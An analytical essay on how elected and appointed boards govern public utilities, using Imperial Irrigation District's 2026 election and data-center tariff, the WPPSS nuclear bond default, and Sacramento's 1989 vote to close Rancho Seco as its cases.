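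Few people who voted skipped the contested IID races. In Division 1, 6 percent of voters left the IID race blank, compared with 4 percent for the county's congressional race. Many more people didn't vote at all. Countywide turnout was about 26 percent, by the same kind of estimate. In November 2025, 36 percent of the county's voters voted in a special election with a single statewide question on the ballot, according to Imperial County's *Election Summary Report* (2025). A candidate who wins a majority in the June primary takes the IID seat without a November run-off, so the smaller primary electorate often decides who wins.

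### The large-load tariff

In September the board voted unanimously for a large-load tariff. KPBS's *Imperial Valley utility adopts new pricing rules* reports that the tariff applies to any customer that needs more than 20 MW, whether or not it is a data center. The customer must pay for the substations and lines IID needs to serve it, provide a cash deposit and commit to 15 years of service. It must also pay for the renewable energy IID has to buy to meet state standards.

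The customer also owes a minimum monthly charge based on at least 85 percent of the energy it has contracted for. If the data center contracted for 330 MW around the clock but found a tenant for only half the building, IID would still bill it for about 280 MW. The minimum charge protects other customers for 15 years, but IID would bear the risk of any longer commitments it took on.

When demand surges, as it does in the desert summer, IID may cut off its largest users first. Paul Rodriguez, the deputy power manager, said an incident in Virginia in 2024 had prompted the staff to examine such rules more closely. Lightning struck a transmission line, 60 data centers suddenly switched to backup power, and grid operators had to act quickly to prevent blackouts.

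IID had been studying a tariff for several years, and utilities in more than a dozen other states already had one, so the board didn't invent these rules to punish Rucci. The rules may even help him. Eugenio acknowledged at the meeting that IID must provide power to applicants who meet its requirements, and now that the board has published those requirements, it will find it harder to reject an unpopular project that meets them.

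The tariff doesn't help the customers who have no vote. Rucci, who lives in the Coachella Valley, sued in August over IID's rate increases there, arguing that the people paying them can't elect the board. He has obvious motives for suing IID, but his complaint is serious. Local control is the usual reason for leaving public utilities' rates unregulated, and Coachella Valley customers don't have it.

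### What is holding up the project

Rucci had promised for months that the data center would use recycled wastewater and no water from the Colorado River. Then the cities of Imperial and El Centro backed out of talks to sell him wastewater, and in May IID rejected his application for river water. In June he sued the district for access to 260 million gallons a year, according to KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River* (2026).

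That is only about 0.03 percent of IID's entitlement, and Rucci says he would offset it by no longer irrigating 160 acres of leased farmland. The amounts roughly match, since an acre of crops in the valley takes five or six acre-feet a year. But under *Abatti*, a landowner has a right to service and not to a quantity of water, so leasing a field probably doesn't entitle him to send its water elsewhere. He would still need the board's approval or a court order.

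The project has suffered bigger setbacks in court than in the election. In September, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt ruled that county officials had illegally shielded it from environmental review (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). A court ruled against the county's emergency moratorium on data centers, finding too little evidence of an immediate threat to public health or safety (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The supervisors voted for a new temporary freeze on October 6, and two of them pressed for a special election on data centers (Suzuki, 2026, *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*). The city of Calexico had banned data centers outright on September 17.

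### How easily a company could win a seat

Cardenas said after the election that voters wanted a government that doesn't "placate to special interests". The result supports his claim, since he won about 65 percent of the vote, up from 51 percent in 2022, against an opponent whose backer outspent him.

But Duran was also a weak candidate. Leal, who was glad to see him lose, said he had attacked IID's leaders without explaining his own plans. Eugenio won about 60 percent in Division 5, where the reporting mentions no developer money behind her opponent, so a comfortable win for an incumbent was not unusual that day. By the end of June, Cardenas himself credited the result to voters' concern for reliability, affordable power and the Colorado River. The developer's support probably hurt Duran, but it's impossible to say by how much.

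Even if Duran had won, he could have done little for the company at first, because he would have been one of five directors and the tariff would still have passed. California's conflict-of-interest law also generally bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect a company that paid them $500 or more in the previous year, so Duran might have had to leave the room whenever the board discussed IVCM's contract.

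Brian Adams, a political scientist at San Diego State University, told KPBS that mailers and social media ads can make a big difference in low-turnout local races. He also said that companies rarely back someone who has worked for them and usually choose a person already active in local politics. A company that did that would attract much less attention. In 2023, IID director J.B. Hamby received $10,000 from a company that shares an address with Controlled Thermal Resources, an energy firm. That firm's planned lithium and geothermal plant would need about 6,500 acre-feet of IID water a year, according to Legal 500's *Fourth District Court Requires Deeper CEQA Review Of Water Supply* (2026). This is more than seven times what the data center would use. Nothing suggests that the donation changed how Hamby voted, and it never became the main issue in an election.

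The result is good evidence that voters will reject a company's own spokesman when neighbors and a local reporter spend months telling them who he is. It is much weaker evidence that they would reject a well-liked challenger whom a company quietly supports. IVCM spent $30,000, or 0.0003 percent of the cost of its project, and could have afforded to contest all three seats, enough for a majority. In 2022, 30 voters switching sides would have unseated Cardenas.

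## Washington Public Power Supply System: lay directors and five nuclear plants

In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), run by a board made up mostly of elected utility commissioners in Washington State, set out to build five nuclear plants at once. It finished one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. The directors lacked the knowledge to manage the project, but many of the experts who advised, financed or supervised them also performed badly, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from choosing directors by election.

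### How county commissioners came to build reactors

Voters in each of Washington's public utility districts elect a few commissioners, usually three. Most districts were too small to build a large power station alone, so in 1957 a group of public utilities formed the Supply System to build for all of them. By 1983 its 23 members were 19 districts and four cities, including Seattle and Tacoma. Each member named one person to the board. Most of these people sat on the elected governing bodies of their own utilities, according to a report by an advisory panel to the governors of Washington and Oregon (Preston, Ellis & Holman, 1983).

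Voters chose the Supply System's directors only indirectly. People in a rural county elected commissioners to look after local power lines and rates, and the commissioners sent a director to supervise the reactors. Many of the directors were farmers, ranchers or small-business owners.

The directors' first two projects worked. By 1967 the Supply System had built a small hydroelectric project and a generating plant that ran on steam from a federal weapons reactor, at a total cost of about $135 million. By 1974 the board had agreed to build five reactors, of three different designs, at two sites. In 1975 the Supply System expected them to cost $5 billion, nearly 40 times as much as everything it had built before.

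### A forecast that went in a circle

The board was following the advice of the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams. Bonneville had warned since 1966 that the region would run out of good dam sites and then out of electricity. In 1968 Bonneville and its customers announced a plan for 20 nuclear plants and two coal plants by 1990.

The demand forecasts behind this plan came from a committee of public and private utilities, which added up its members' figures. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body that Congress set up in 1980, many small utilities had no forecaster, so Bonneville forecast their demand. The utilities passed these numbers to the committee, which reported the total back to Bonneville. A director who compared his utility's forecast with the committee's and Bonneville's would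 have found that all three agreed, without learning that they were largely the same forecast.

The forecasters mostly extended recent growth in a straight line. They assumed that power was so cheap in the Northwest that a price increase would not reduce how much customers used. Their predictions were 600 to 1,600 MW too high each year, or roughly the output of half a reactor to one and a half reactors. In the mid-1970s the committee cut its growth forecast from 4.9 percent a year to 3.9 percent. Over 15 years, demand would double at the old rate and grow by 78 percent at the new one.

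In 1976 Seattle's city council approved an early agreement on plants 4 and 5, and an environmental group sued. To settle the suit, the city commissioned an independent study of its future electricity demand. The study found that conservation could replace much of the new supply, and that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive. That July, after contentious hearings, the council voted to stay out of the two plants. The Eugene Water and Electric Board in Oregon, which has an elected board, also declined to join.

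Seattle's council members had no more expertise in nuclear power than the commissioners who signed up that same month, but they had an outside forecast. Bonneville had a similar forecast from a consultant, who found that conservation could be as much as six times cheaper than nuclear power. Bonneville withheld the study until October, after 88 utilities had signed, though the conclusions had already leaked to reporters.

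Bonneville had also been pressing the utilities hard, and one utility official later called it "the Godfather". In June 1976 its administrator, Donald Hodel, formally notified the utilities that Bonneville might not be able to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s. A small district that bought nearly all its power from Bonneville could hardly ignore that warning.

### Contracts to pay for power that might never come

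Bonneville couldn't legally build plants itself, so for plants 1, 2 and 3 it used an arrangement called net billing. Suppose a local utility owed Bonneville $20,000 a month for power and owed the Supply System $15,000 for its share of a plant. In effect, the $15,000 went to the Supply System, and Bonneville accepted the remaining $5,000 as full payment. Bonneville recovered the $15,000 by charging all its customers more. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, explained that Bonneville, and therefore its customers, would ultimately pay all the costs of two plants and 70 percent of the third.

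In 1972, new federal tax rules ended net billing for later projects, so the 88 utilities that joined plants 4 and 5 took the risk themselves. They signed "take-or-pay" contracts, which required each utility to pay its share of the cost whether or not the plants ever produced electricity. Other utilities had already used similar contracts to finance dams and power stations that succeeded.

Only 19 of the 88 utilities belonged to the Supply System and had a seat on its board. The other 69, some as far away as Wyoming and Utah, would also have to pay for the plants but had no vote on the board and had to rely on a participants' committee. The committee had to approve certain decisions but took little part in substantive matters in the early years, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions* (1988).

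In February 1977, when long-term bond sales began, a utility with 1 percent of the Supply System's share was responsible for about $34 million. By May 1981, that amount had risen to about $111 million.

Customers saw none of this on their bills. Unless the project ended early, the participants owed nothing until the plants were finished or until 1988. Meanwhile, the Supply System borrowed more to pay the interest on its earlier bonds. By 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed for plants 4 and 5 went to interest. Commissioners liked this arrangement because it spared them from raising rates, but voters who judged them by the monthly bill had no reason to complain until the money had been spent.

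### The estimates

The SEC collected the successive cost estimates for plants 4 and 5, in millions of dollars:

| Date | Plant 4 | Plant 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1975 | 1,009 | 1,210 | 2,219 |
| January 1977 | 1,610 | 1,951 | 3,561 |
| January 1978 | 1,870 | 2,018 | 3,888 |
| July 1978 | 1,915 | 2,129 | 4,044 |
| January 1979 | 2,251 | 2,492 | 4,743 |
| July 1979 | 2,580 | 2,753 | 5,333 |
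| July 1980 | 3,614 | 4,002 | 7,616 |
| November 1980 (undisclosed) | 4,932 | 4,975 | 9,907 |
| May 1981 | 5,510 | 6,261 | 11,771 |

Some of the increase was beyond the Supply System's control. Its staff told a US Senate committee that changing safety rules accounted for half of the overruns in the first four years, according to the magazine Financial History (2022). The staff had a reason to blame regulators, but reactor builders across the country made the same complaint. The interest rate on the bonds for plants 4 and 5 also nearly doubled, from 5.93 percent in February 1977 to 11.77 percent in March 1981.

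Other causes were internal to the Supply System. Engineers were still designing the plants while contractors built them, so crews repeatedly had to change finished work. Managers also deliberately kept the budgets low, calling them "tight but attainable," because they believed contractors would spend whatever a looser budget allowed. This was a reasonable way to put pressure on contractors, but it made the budgets poor estimates of the plants' cost for the board and investors.

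Bonneville suspected this and insisted on an outside analysis in 1977. The consultants gave plant 2 a 3 to 7 percent chance of staying within its budget. A second study, in January 1978, put the chance of meeting the schedule at 20 percent for plant 1, 0 percent for plant 2 and 6 percent for plant 3.

### What the directors heard

In July 1980 the board voted on a budget of $15.9 billion for the five plants. The staff estimated about a 20 percent chance that it would be enough. The budget also left out the cost of a strike that had shut down three of the projects and of a crane collapse that had disrupted the other two. Another $1.5 billion would have raised the chance to 50 percent, and Bonneville was already using the higher figure for the three plants it was paying for.

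Before the vote, an aide at Seattle's utility wrote in an internal memo that he disliked accepting a budget with "only a one in five probability of achievement". Seattle's director objected to the low odds during the vote and abstained from approving the budgets as estimates of the final cost, but the board adopted them. A director did not need a degree in nuclear engineering to see the problem. Seattle was big enough to have staff of its own, outside the Supply System, who read the budget, but many other members were not.

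The next important estimate, a possible increase of $3 billion, never reached the board. Managers discussed it in November 1980, after the strike ended, and considered announcing half of it then and half later. The chief financial officer told Robert Ferguson, the new managing director, that he would have to disclose all of it at once. Ferguson ordered a one-week review of every project. On November 16 the review produced a total of $20.4 billion, almost $4.5 billion more than the budget the board had adopted four months earlier.

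Ferguson rejected the figure and told everyone present to keep it confidential. One manager testified that Ferguson threatened to fire anyone who disclosed it prematurely. Four days later the Supply System's financial adviser warned the participants' committee that money was critically short, but nobody told the committee about the new estimate. The next day, Ferguson told the board's executive committee that his staff had conducted "a detailed review" and found $1.38 billion in additional costs.

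Ferguson had some reason to leave out the total. His staff had estimated it in a week and told him they had little confidence in it. They were most confident in the narrower costs that he chose to report. But in May the full budget came in $7.8 billion above the previous one, so the estimate he suppressed had been too low. In the meantime the Supply System had sold another $400 million of bonds for plants 4 and 5.

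A better board would have asked for a range of possible costs as well as a single estimate, and would have hired someone to check the figures. It might also have asked whether the region still needed the power. The last bond sale for plants 4 and 5 took place on March 17, 1981. The next day, the utilities' planners discussed a new forecast that cut the coming year's expected demand by 2,676 MW, more than the two plants could have produced together.

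The participants started asking hard questions in October 1980, when the Supply System wanted them to take responsibility for short-term debt. Now that they might soon have to pay, their committee asked for a study of slowing or ending the project. Some small utilities may have learned from the newspaper how much they owed. In *Cracks in the Foundation for WPPSS*, Clingman recalls that he and a fellow activist worked out the debt per customer for each utility and sent the figures to local papers as letters to the editor. At a Supply System meeting, someone from a rural cooperative then stood up and waved one of the letters. This is a campaigner's recollection, but it fits the rest of the record.

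### The default

Ferguson announced the new estimates on May 29, 1981, and recommended a temporary halt to plants 4 and 5. The Supply System had already borrowed $2.25 billion for them, as much as the original estimate of their entire cost. Plant 4 was 16 percent complete and plant 5 was 11 percent complete. Underwriters refused to sell more bonds unless the participants began paying half of the interest. The participants refused, and the Supply System abandoned both plants in January 1982.

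In November 1981, voters approved by a wide margin an initiative that required a public vote on borrowing for large new power plants. The requirement was sensible, but it would have been more useful in 1974.

The contracts still obliged the participants to repay the bonds. On June 15, 1983, the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's cities and utility districts had lacked the authority to sign them. State law let these utilities buy electricity or build and own plants. Under the take-or-pay contracts, they would own nothing and might never receive any electricity, so the court treated the contracts as guarantees of somebody else's plant. Those utilities accounted for about 68 percent of the Supply System's share of the cost, and later rulings released the other participants. The Supply System defaulted in the summer of 1983.

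Expert lawyers had approved the contracts. They had used court cases or new legislation to settle similar doubts about earlier projects, but they testified that they hadn't considered a test case for the Washington utilities. They examined all 88 contracts and were prepared to vouch for only 72. They didn't tell investors or the other 16 utilities this. In ten of the 16 cases, they held back because they doubted that the utility had the authority to sign.

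The court's ruling moved most of the loss on plants 4 and 5 from ratepayers to bondholders, many of them individuals who had bought shares in investment trusts. Ratepayers did pay for plants 1 and 3, which the Supply System stopped building in 1982 and 1983 and never finished. Bonneville's rates rose more than sixfold between 1979 and 1983. In 2020 Bonneville paid $87 million in debt service on the two plants, and it will not finish paying until 2044.

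### The inquiries and the new board

The Washington State Senate committee that investigated the Supply System published its findings in the spring of 1981 and blamed mismanagement for much of the increase in cost. It also found that the Supply System and its participants understood the participants' obligations differently. *Background Material on WPPSS Financing* (Eschels, 1981), a memo to senators, lists some of the committee's remedies. Each participant would have to review every year how it would repay its share of any short-term debt, and the Supply System would need more than one financial adviser. Eschels noted that the agency expected to borrow $200 million every 45 days, which left it little bargaining power because investors who disliked the interest rate could wait for the next sale. The memo did not mention the $20.4 billion estimate, which managers had kept to themselves for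 three months.

The SEC's staff focused mainly on what investors had been told, so they wrote more about managers, bankers and lawyers than about directors. They found that the underwriters hadn't investigated the projects and that the two main credit-rating agencies had kept the bonds at A1 and A+ through four years of bad news. In late 1979 an employee who bought the bonds for Merrill Lynch's investment trusts worried that the market might collapse if the trusts stopped buying, and the trusts continued to buy.

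The SEC brought no charges, partly because it found it hard to assign blame among so many parties. Howard Sitzer, a former Merrill Lynch analyst who had issued one of the first public warnings, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not satisfied (*WPPSS Probe Ends With No Charges Filed*).

Two weeks before Ferguson announced the halt, the governor signed the Washington State Legislature's *Joint Operating Agencies, Nuclear Power Plants-Executive Board* (1981), which created an executive board to run the nuclear program. After further changes in 1982, the executive board had 11 members. The full board chose five of its own members and three outsiders, and the governor appointed three more outsiders. Representatives of the member utilities were now a minority on the body that supervised the reactors.

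The rules for the outsiders, in the Washington State Legislature's *2021 Revised Code of Washington* (2021), are stricter about independence than about knowledge. Outside directors may not have any connection with Bonneville or with an electric utility in the four northwestern states, and they may not be underwriters or financial advisers to the agency. They must either have relevant expertise or be "representative of policymakers in business, finance, or science", so a retired banker who has never visited a reactor could qualify. This emphasis seems right. The old board had plenty of expert advice, but most of it came from people who wanted the plants built. (California later put appointed members on the elected board of a troubled water district.)

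The Washington State Legislature left the full board the decision to start, end or dismantle a power plant. The member utilities can still commit the agency to a new reactor, and the executive board must then ensure it is built.

### An appointed board makes a similar mistake

Santee Cooper, a utility owned by the state of South Carolina, has directors appointed by the governor with the state senate's consent, not elected by voters. It owned 45 percent of two new reactors at the V.C. Summer nuclear station. South Carolina Electric & Gas, an investor-owned company, held the other 55 percent and managed the project.

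The owners abandoned the reactors on July 31, 2017, after spending about $9 billion. Santee Cooper's share was about $4.7 billion, including interest, and it calculated that finishing the reactors would have brought its total to $11.4 billion. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, had gone bankrupt in March. Santee Cooper recovered just under $1 billion through a guarantee from Westinghouse's parent, Toshiba. Santee Cooper's customers were left with most of the remaining debt.

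Santee Cooper's managers had come to distrust the contractors' schedule and pressed for an outside review, which the engineering firm Bechtel carried out. In February 2016 Bechtel reported that the schedule was unrealistic. Executives of both owners knew of the findings, but the public did not see the report until the governor released it in September 2017. Kevin Marsh, the chief executive of the parent company of the investor-owned partner, later pleaded guilty to fraud for misleading people about the project's progress and received a two-year prison sentence.

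Much as in November 1980, experts produced an unwelcome estimate, managers kept it from the people who would pay, and construction continued. Santee Cooper had the kind of independent review that the Supply System's directors should have demanded, but the project stopped only 17 months later, after its contractor had gone bankrupt.

The Supply System lost more money than the owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Its bondholders had put $2.25 billion into plants 4 and 5, and by late 1983 ratepayers had invested more than $5 billion in plants 1 and 3. That comes to about $18 billion in 2017 prices, twice what the two owners together spent at V.C. Summer. But the Supply System had four failed plants and South Carolina had two, so the loss per plant was about the same.

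Private utilities in the Northwest weren't much better at predicting demand. They had contributed to the same forecasts and planned four more reactors. Preston, Ellis & Holman record that these companies spent large sums on engineering and equipment but never began construction. They therefore avoided a much bigger loss, probably more because the projects moved slowly than because their boards had better judgment.

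### How much to blame on elections

Elections didn't cause the rise in nuclear construction costs, managers' habit of hiding bad news, or the bad forecasts, which appointed federal officials and private companies shared. Bonneville had engineers at the sites, access to the books of plants 1, 2 and 3, and the power to reject their budgets, according to GAO's *Status of Bonneville Power Administration's Efforts To Improve Its Oversight* (1984). Bonneville got some estimates raised, but costs still ran far out of control.

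Lay directors probably made things worse. The July 1980 vote is the best evidence, because the directors knew the odds and approved the budget anyway. A board with a few experienced builders would have been more likely to ask for the higher figure, and might have refused to start five reactors when the agency had never built one. But appointed boards can also consist of laypeople, and Santee Cooper's chairman in the project's last years was a lawyer. The comparison with South Carolina is therefore a fair test of whether appointment prevents this kind of disaster, but it doesn't show what a board of experts would have done.

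The Supply System postponed its bills, and this is the part of its failure most closely tied to elections. Elected commissioners had a strong reason to prefer a plan that kept rates low for a decade, and voters whose rates had not risen had little reason to look into what their commissioners had signed. Even this was not unique to elected boards. In South Carolina, state law let the investor-owned partner charge its customers during construction, and nine rate increases did not stop the project.

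Voters were also several steps removed from the decision. They elected a district's commissioners, who named a director, who relied on a managing director. Most of the 88 utilities had no director representing them. Seattle's city council made the best decision of any elected body. It voted in public on its own city's share, with an independent forecast to consult.

### Energy Northwest and Amazon

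The Supply System now calls itself Energy Northwest. The plant it completed, now the Columbia Generating Station, began operating in 1984. It cost $3.2 billion instead of the planned $465 million. It can produce about 1,200 MW, and Bonneville buys all its output. The agency reported in 2013 that the plant had reached the top quarter of the industry for performance. That year, a consultant for an antinuclear physicians' group calculated that replacing the plant's output with power bought on the market would save at least $1.7 billion by 2043. A consultant for Energy Northwest calculated that keeping the plant open would save $1.6 billion compared with a new gas plant.

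The reformed board has thus overseen a working reactor for four decades. It has never had to build one from the start, but it may soon. In October 2024 Amazon agreed to pay for the early development of small reactors beside the Columbia plant. The first phase would have four X-energy reactors totaling 320 MW, and Amazon would have the right to buy the power. Energy Northwest could add eight more, for a total of 960 MW. The partners' October 2025 schedule has construction starting by the end of the decade and the reactors running in the 2030s.

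Amazon is paying for the early work, which removes one danger that the region's ratepayers faced in the 1970s. Before the utilities' representatives vote to build, they need to know who will pay if the reactors cost several times the estimate or Amazon no longer wants the electricity.

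## Sacramento: voters close a nuclear plant

On June 6, 1989, voters in and around Sacramento, California, closed the Rancho Seco nuclear power station, which their utility owned and ran. American voters had never before shut down a licensed, working reactor. The federal regulator had not asked for the closure, and the utility's elected board had resisted it for two years.

### The district and its reactor

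The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) supplies electricity to Sacramento County and part of neighboring Placer County. It dates from 1923 and had revenue of nearly $2 billion in 2023. Seven directors govern it, each elected by the voters of one ward for a four-year term. In the 1980s there were five directors.

According to Sabey's *Sacramento Turns Out Rancho Seco*, SMUD planned the reactor in the mid-1960s and voters overwhelmingly approved it. Sabey was a law student who sympathized with the plant's opponents and interviewed several of them. The plant started up in 1974 and could produce 913 MW, nearly enough for the whole district. Babcock & Wilcox designed it much like Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979.

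Rancho Seco broke down often in its first 18 months and then ran well for a while. After Three Mile Island, SMUD fought off calls to close it and tried to prove the plant's worth by keeping rates low. *Voters Reject Rancho Seco Nuclear Plant* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded the district had kept rates low by ignoring routine maintenance. An elected board has an incentive to do this because customers notice a rate increase at once, while skipped maintenance may cause no trouble for years.

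Over its lifetime the plant produced only 38 percent of what it could have produced running constantly at full power. The industry average was about 65 percent. A reactor costs nearly as much to run badly as to run well, so the cost of its electricity depends heavily on this percentage. If Rancho Seco cost $200 million a year, its electricity would cost 6.6 cents per kilowatt-hour at 38 percent and 3.6 cents at 70 percent. Most of the argument about whether to keep the plant was about which percentage to expect.

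### The accident of December 1985

Before dawn on December 26, 1985, a single faulty component cut power to the system that controlled many of the plant's pumps and valves. Several valves moved automatically, and the operators could no longer work them from the control room. The reactor shut itself down, but too much water kept flowing into the steam generators, cooling the reactor by 180°F in 26 minutes. A reactor vessel can crack if it cools too quickly under pressure.

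The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Integrated Control System Power and Overcooling Transient at Rancho Seco* describes how workers tried to close the valves by hand. One worker damaged a valve by forcing it with a wrench. The backup valve had seized because nobody had maintained it since the plant opened. The operators eventually restored power by closing two switches in a cabinet. Nobody had trained them for this failure. The plant's emergency procedures didn't cover it either, although guidelines from the owners of similar reactors did.

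The investigators did not think the accident had seriously threatened the vessel, which would have had to cool another 215°F while still under high pressure for that to happen. But they found that SMUD and the commission's own staff had largely known about the weaknesses that caused the accident. Since nobody had fixed them, the investigators wrote, the incident "should have been expected."

The plant stayed closed for 27 months. Repairs and replacement power cost over $440 million, more than the plant had originally cost. The district had 426,000 customers, according to The Press' *Locals force nuclear power plant to close* (1989), so this came to about $1,000 each. Rates rose by 90 percent between 1985 and 1989. SMUD went through four general managers and five plant managers in four years, according to a letter, cited by Sabey, that the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations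 sent to the board.

### The board's rival measure

A citizens' group, Sacramentans for Safe Energy, collected 50,000 signatures for a ballot measure to close the plant and presented them to the board in the summer of 1987. The board claimed it could decide whether to hold an election. The group sued, and a court ordered the board to set a date, but by then it was too late for the November ballot.

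SMUD's general manager also advised the directors to abandon the plant. They rejected his advice and wrote their own measure just before the deadline for the June ballot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Board Moves to Let Voters Decide Fate of Rancho Seco Plant*. The citizens' proposal became Measure B and the board's Measure C. Measure C promised a trial of about 18 months, a search for a buyer, and a second vote before the plant could keep running. It also required SMUD to close the plant if output fell below 50 percent for four months in a row after 1988.

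| Measure | Date | Effect of a "yes" vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | June 7, 1988 | Close the plant unless voters later agree to reopen it | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| C | June 7, 1988 | Run the plant for a trial period, then vote again | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| K | June 6, 1989 | Let SMUD keep operating the plant | 46.6% | 53.4% |

Measure B lost narrowly, by about 2,000 votes. The board's late alternative probably saved the plant by giving doubtful voters an option between immediate closure and an open-ended commitment. It also gave them a standard for judging the plant a year later. Supporters had promised that the rebuilt reactor would reach 70 percent of capacity, and voters could check in the newspaper whether it did.

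### The trial year

The plant restarted smoothly, but the district still had problems. The board fired its general manager within days of the 1988 vote, and within a month SMUD had announced rate increases of 16.7 percent. Two of the five directors decided not to run again, and voters later defeated a third, so most of the board changed before the second vote.

The plant ran well that summer, and the board moved the second vote forward to June 1989. The breakdowns resumed in December, when a valve failed and the operators let a steam generator boil dry. Trouble with a water pump later closed the plant for 41 days. SMUD first blamed a contractor, then disciplined 20 of its own employees.

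Even a voter who read the news carefully would have struggled to tell what experts thought of Rancho Seco. On December 20 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission criticized SMUD for trying to run the plant with valves the utility knew didn't work. The next day the commission took Rancho Seco off its list of the country's worst nuclear plants. It published a favorable review in March, one day after faulty pumps shut the plant down again. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations called the reactor "a potentially valuable resource" but warned that its performance would not change much unless SMUD solved its management problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Rancho Seco A-Plant Facing a Live-or-Die Decision From Voters* reports all of these assessments.

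The same article says the plant ran at 44 percent of capacity during the trial year. The newspaper's election-night report gives 38 percent, which may be the lifetime average instead. Both are far below the promised 70 percent, though the plant did reach that level in May, the last full month before the vote.

SMUD had also commissioned its own studies. One came from a group of community leaders, chaired by the district's chief executive, that included senior SMUD officials known to favor nuclear power. Sabey reports that this group also concluded that the district would be better off without the plant.

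### The vote of June 6, 1989

Measure K asked voters to adopt an "ordinance providing that SMUD may continue to operate Rancho Seco," so a "no" vote was a vote for closure. "No" won by 53.4 to 46.6 percent, with turnout of about 40 percent of registered voters, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacramento Voters Shut Down Nuclear Plant*. With about 530,000 registered voters, that implies a margin of roughly 14,000 votes. By comparison, about 26 percent of Imperial County's voters took part in the 2026 primary that decided its utility seats. A yes-or-no question about a famous reactor seems to attract more voters than an election for directors.

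The plant's supporters had more money. By the end of May they had raised more than $300,000, most of it from the nuclear industry, while their opponents had raised more than $170,000. Sabey puts the final totals at about $1 million and $250,000 but gives no source. Bechtel and Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the plant and stood to earn an estimated $30 million for helping to run it, gave $94,400 in cash and services. The closure campaign also relied on outsiders. Its largest donor, Campaign California, a group founded by Democratic state legislator Tom Hayden, gave $75,000.

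A poll the week before the vote showed closure ahead by about ten points among all respondents, and closure won by about seven. The industry's spending may have narrowed the gap a little, but it couldn't change the rates customers had been paying.

### Closing the plant

SMUD began shutting the reactor down the next day. The vote was not formally binding, but a majority of the directors had promised to respect the result. The board's president, Joseph Buonaiuto, still wanted to sell the plant to someone who would run it. In April, the board's chair had talked of selling it for one dollar even if the voters chose closure.

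Selling the plant was a real loophole. In 1988 a judge had ruled Measure C binding but doubted whether it would be if SMUD chose to sell the plant, as the Los Angeles Times' *The State* reports. Over the summer of 1989 the district negotiated with a consortium led by Quadrex, a company that had never operated a nuclear power plant. The closure campaign had a lawsuit ready in case of a sale. In September the board rejected the consortium's $250 million offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989). The voters got the closure they had voted for, but it took a cooperative board and probably the threat of a lawsuit.

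The reactor had supplied more than a third of SMUD's energy. SMUD replaced that electricity by buying power from its investor-owned neighbors, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison. The closure would have been much riskier if those utilities had had no power to spare.

In 1990 the board hired S. David Freeman as general manager. He had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, where he halted work on several reactors. At SMUD he treated conservation as a substitute for a power station. The district paid customers to get rid of old refrigerators and gave away shade trees to reduce the need for air conditioning. It also added wind, solar and gas-fired generation. Freeman left in 1994, and rates stayed flat for most of the decade.

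SMUD's households have lately paid roughly half as much per kilowatt-hour as PG&E's, and they generally spend less time without power. This is weak evidence about whether the 1989 vote was wise, because PG&E has to maintain lines through hundreds of miles of forest and pay for the wildfires those lines start, while SMUD serves a compact, mostly urban area and can borrow tax-free. The worst predictions were still wrong, since closing SMUD's largest power plant didn't ruin the district.

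### Did the voters judge well?

Voters had good evidence about whether SMUD could run a reactor. They could see their bills and read about each breakdown, and they knew that the managers kept leaving and that the plant had missed its target. A few days before the election, they also read accusations that SMUD had covered up illegal radioactive discharges.

The voters could not judge the condition of the reactor vessel or the likelihood of another accident. Even the regulator had trouble judging such risks. In March 1978 somebody at Rancho Seco dropped a light bulb, which disabled many of the instruments and caused severe overcooling. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission memo later concluded that a slightly different course of events could have damaged the core, even if no other equipment had failed. The commission recognized this only after Three Mile Island.

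The closure campaign's polls found that most people didn't want to decide about nuclear power. Mulholland, one of the campaign's leaders, recalls in InsuranceNewsNet's *30 years ago, voters forced shutdown of Rancho Seco nuclear plant* that they felt it was "above their pay grade." Most of them supported nuclear energy in principle. So the campaign talked about money and reliability. Its television advertisement showed a baseball team striking out, with another of the plant's problems appearing on the screen at each missed swing.

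The case for keeping the plant was better than its record suggests. SMUD had already paid for the repairs and could not recover the money whichever way people voted, so the relevant question was how well the rebuilt plant would perform. One bad year under unsettled management was limited evidence of that. Closure would cost at least $210 million, by the general manager's estimate, and the district had saved only a small part of that. Supporters also warned of dirtier air. If gas plants replaced the reactor's typical output of 2.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, they would emit more than a million tons of carbon dioxide annually.

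Later events strengthened this case. American reactors ran at about 65 percent of capacity in the late 1980s and about 90 percent in the early 2000s. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, a near twin of Rancho Seco, ran well until 2019. But Davis-Besse in Ohio, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, had to close for two years after inspectors found in 2002 that acid had eaten nearly through the lid of its reactor vessel. Under SMUD's management, Rancho Seco might have run well or badly. A competent outside operator would have improved its chances, but Bechtel and Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the plant, refused to take over the license and its liability, so ratepayers could reasonably refuse the plant's risks too.

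Closing the plant was therefore sensible on the evidence available in 1989, though possibly a mistake in hindsight. The decision was mainly a judgment about SMUD's managers, and voters were fairly well placed to make it because they had been paying for the plant during its 15 years of operation. Washington's voters, by contrast, had seen almost nothing on their bills while their utilities borrowed for plants that didn't exist yet.

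The federal regulator's power to shut any reactor also limited the harm that voters could do. Voters who overestimated the danger would lose money and low-carbon electricity, but the regulator could still step in if they underestimated it.

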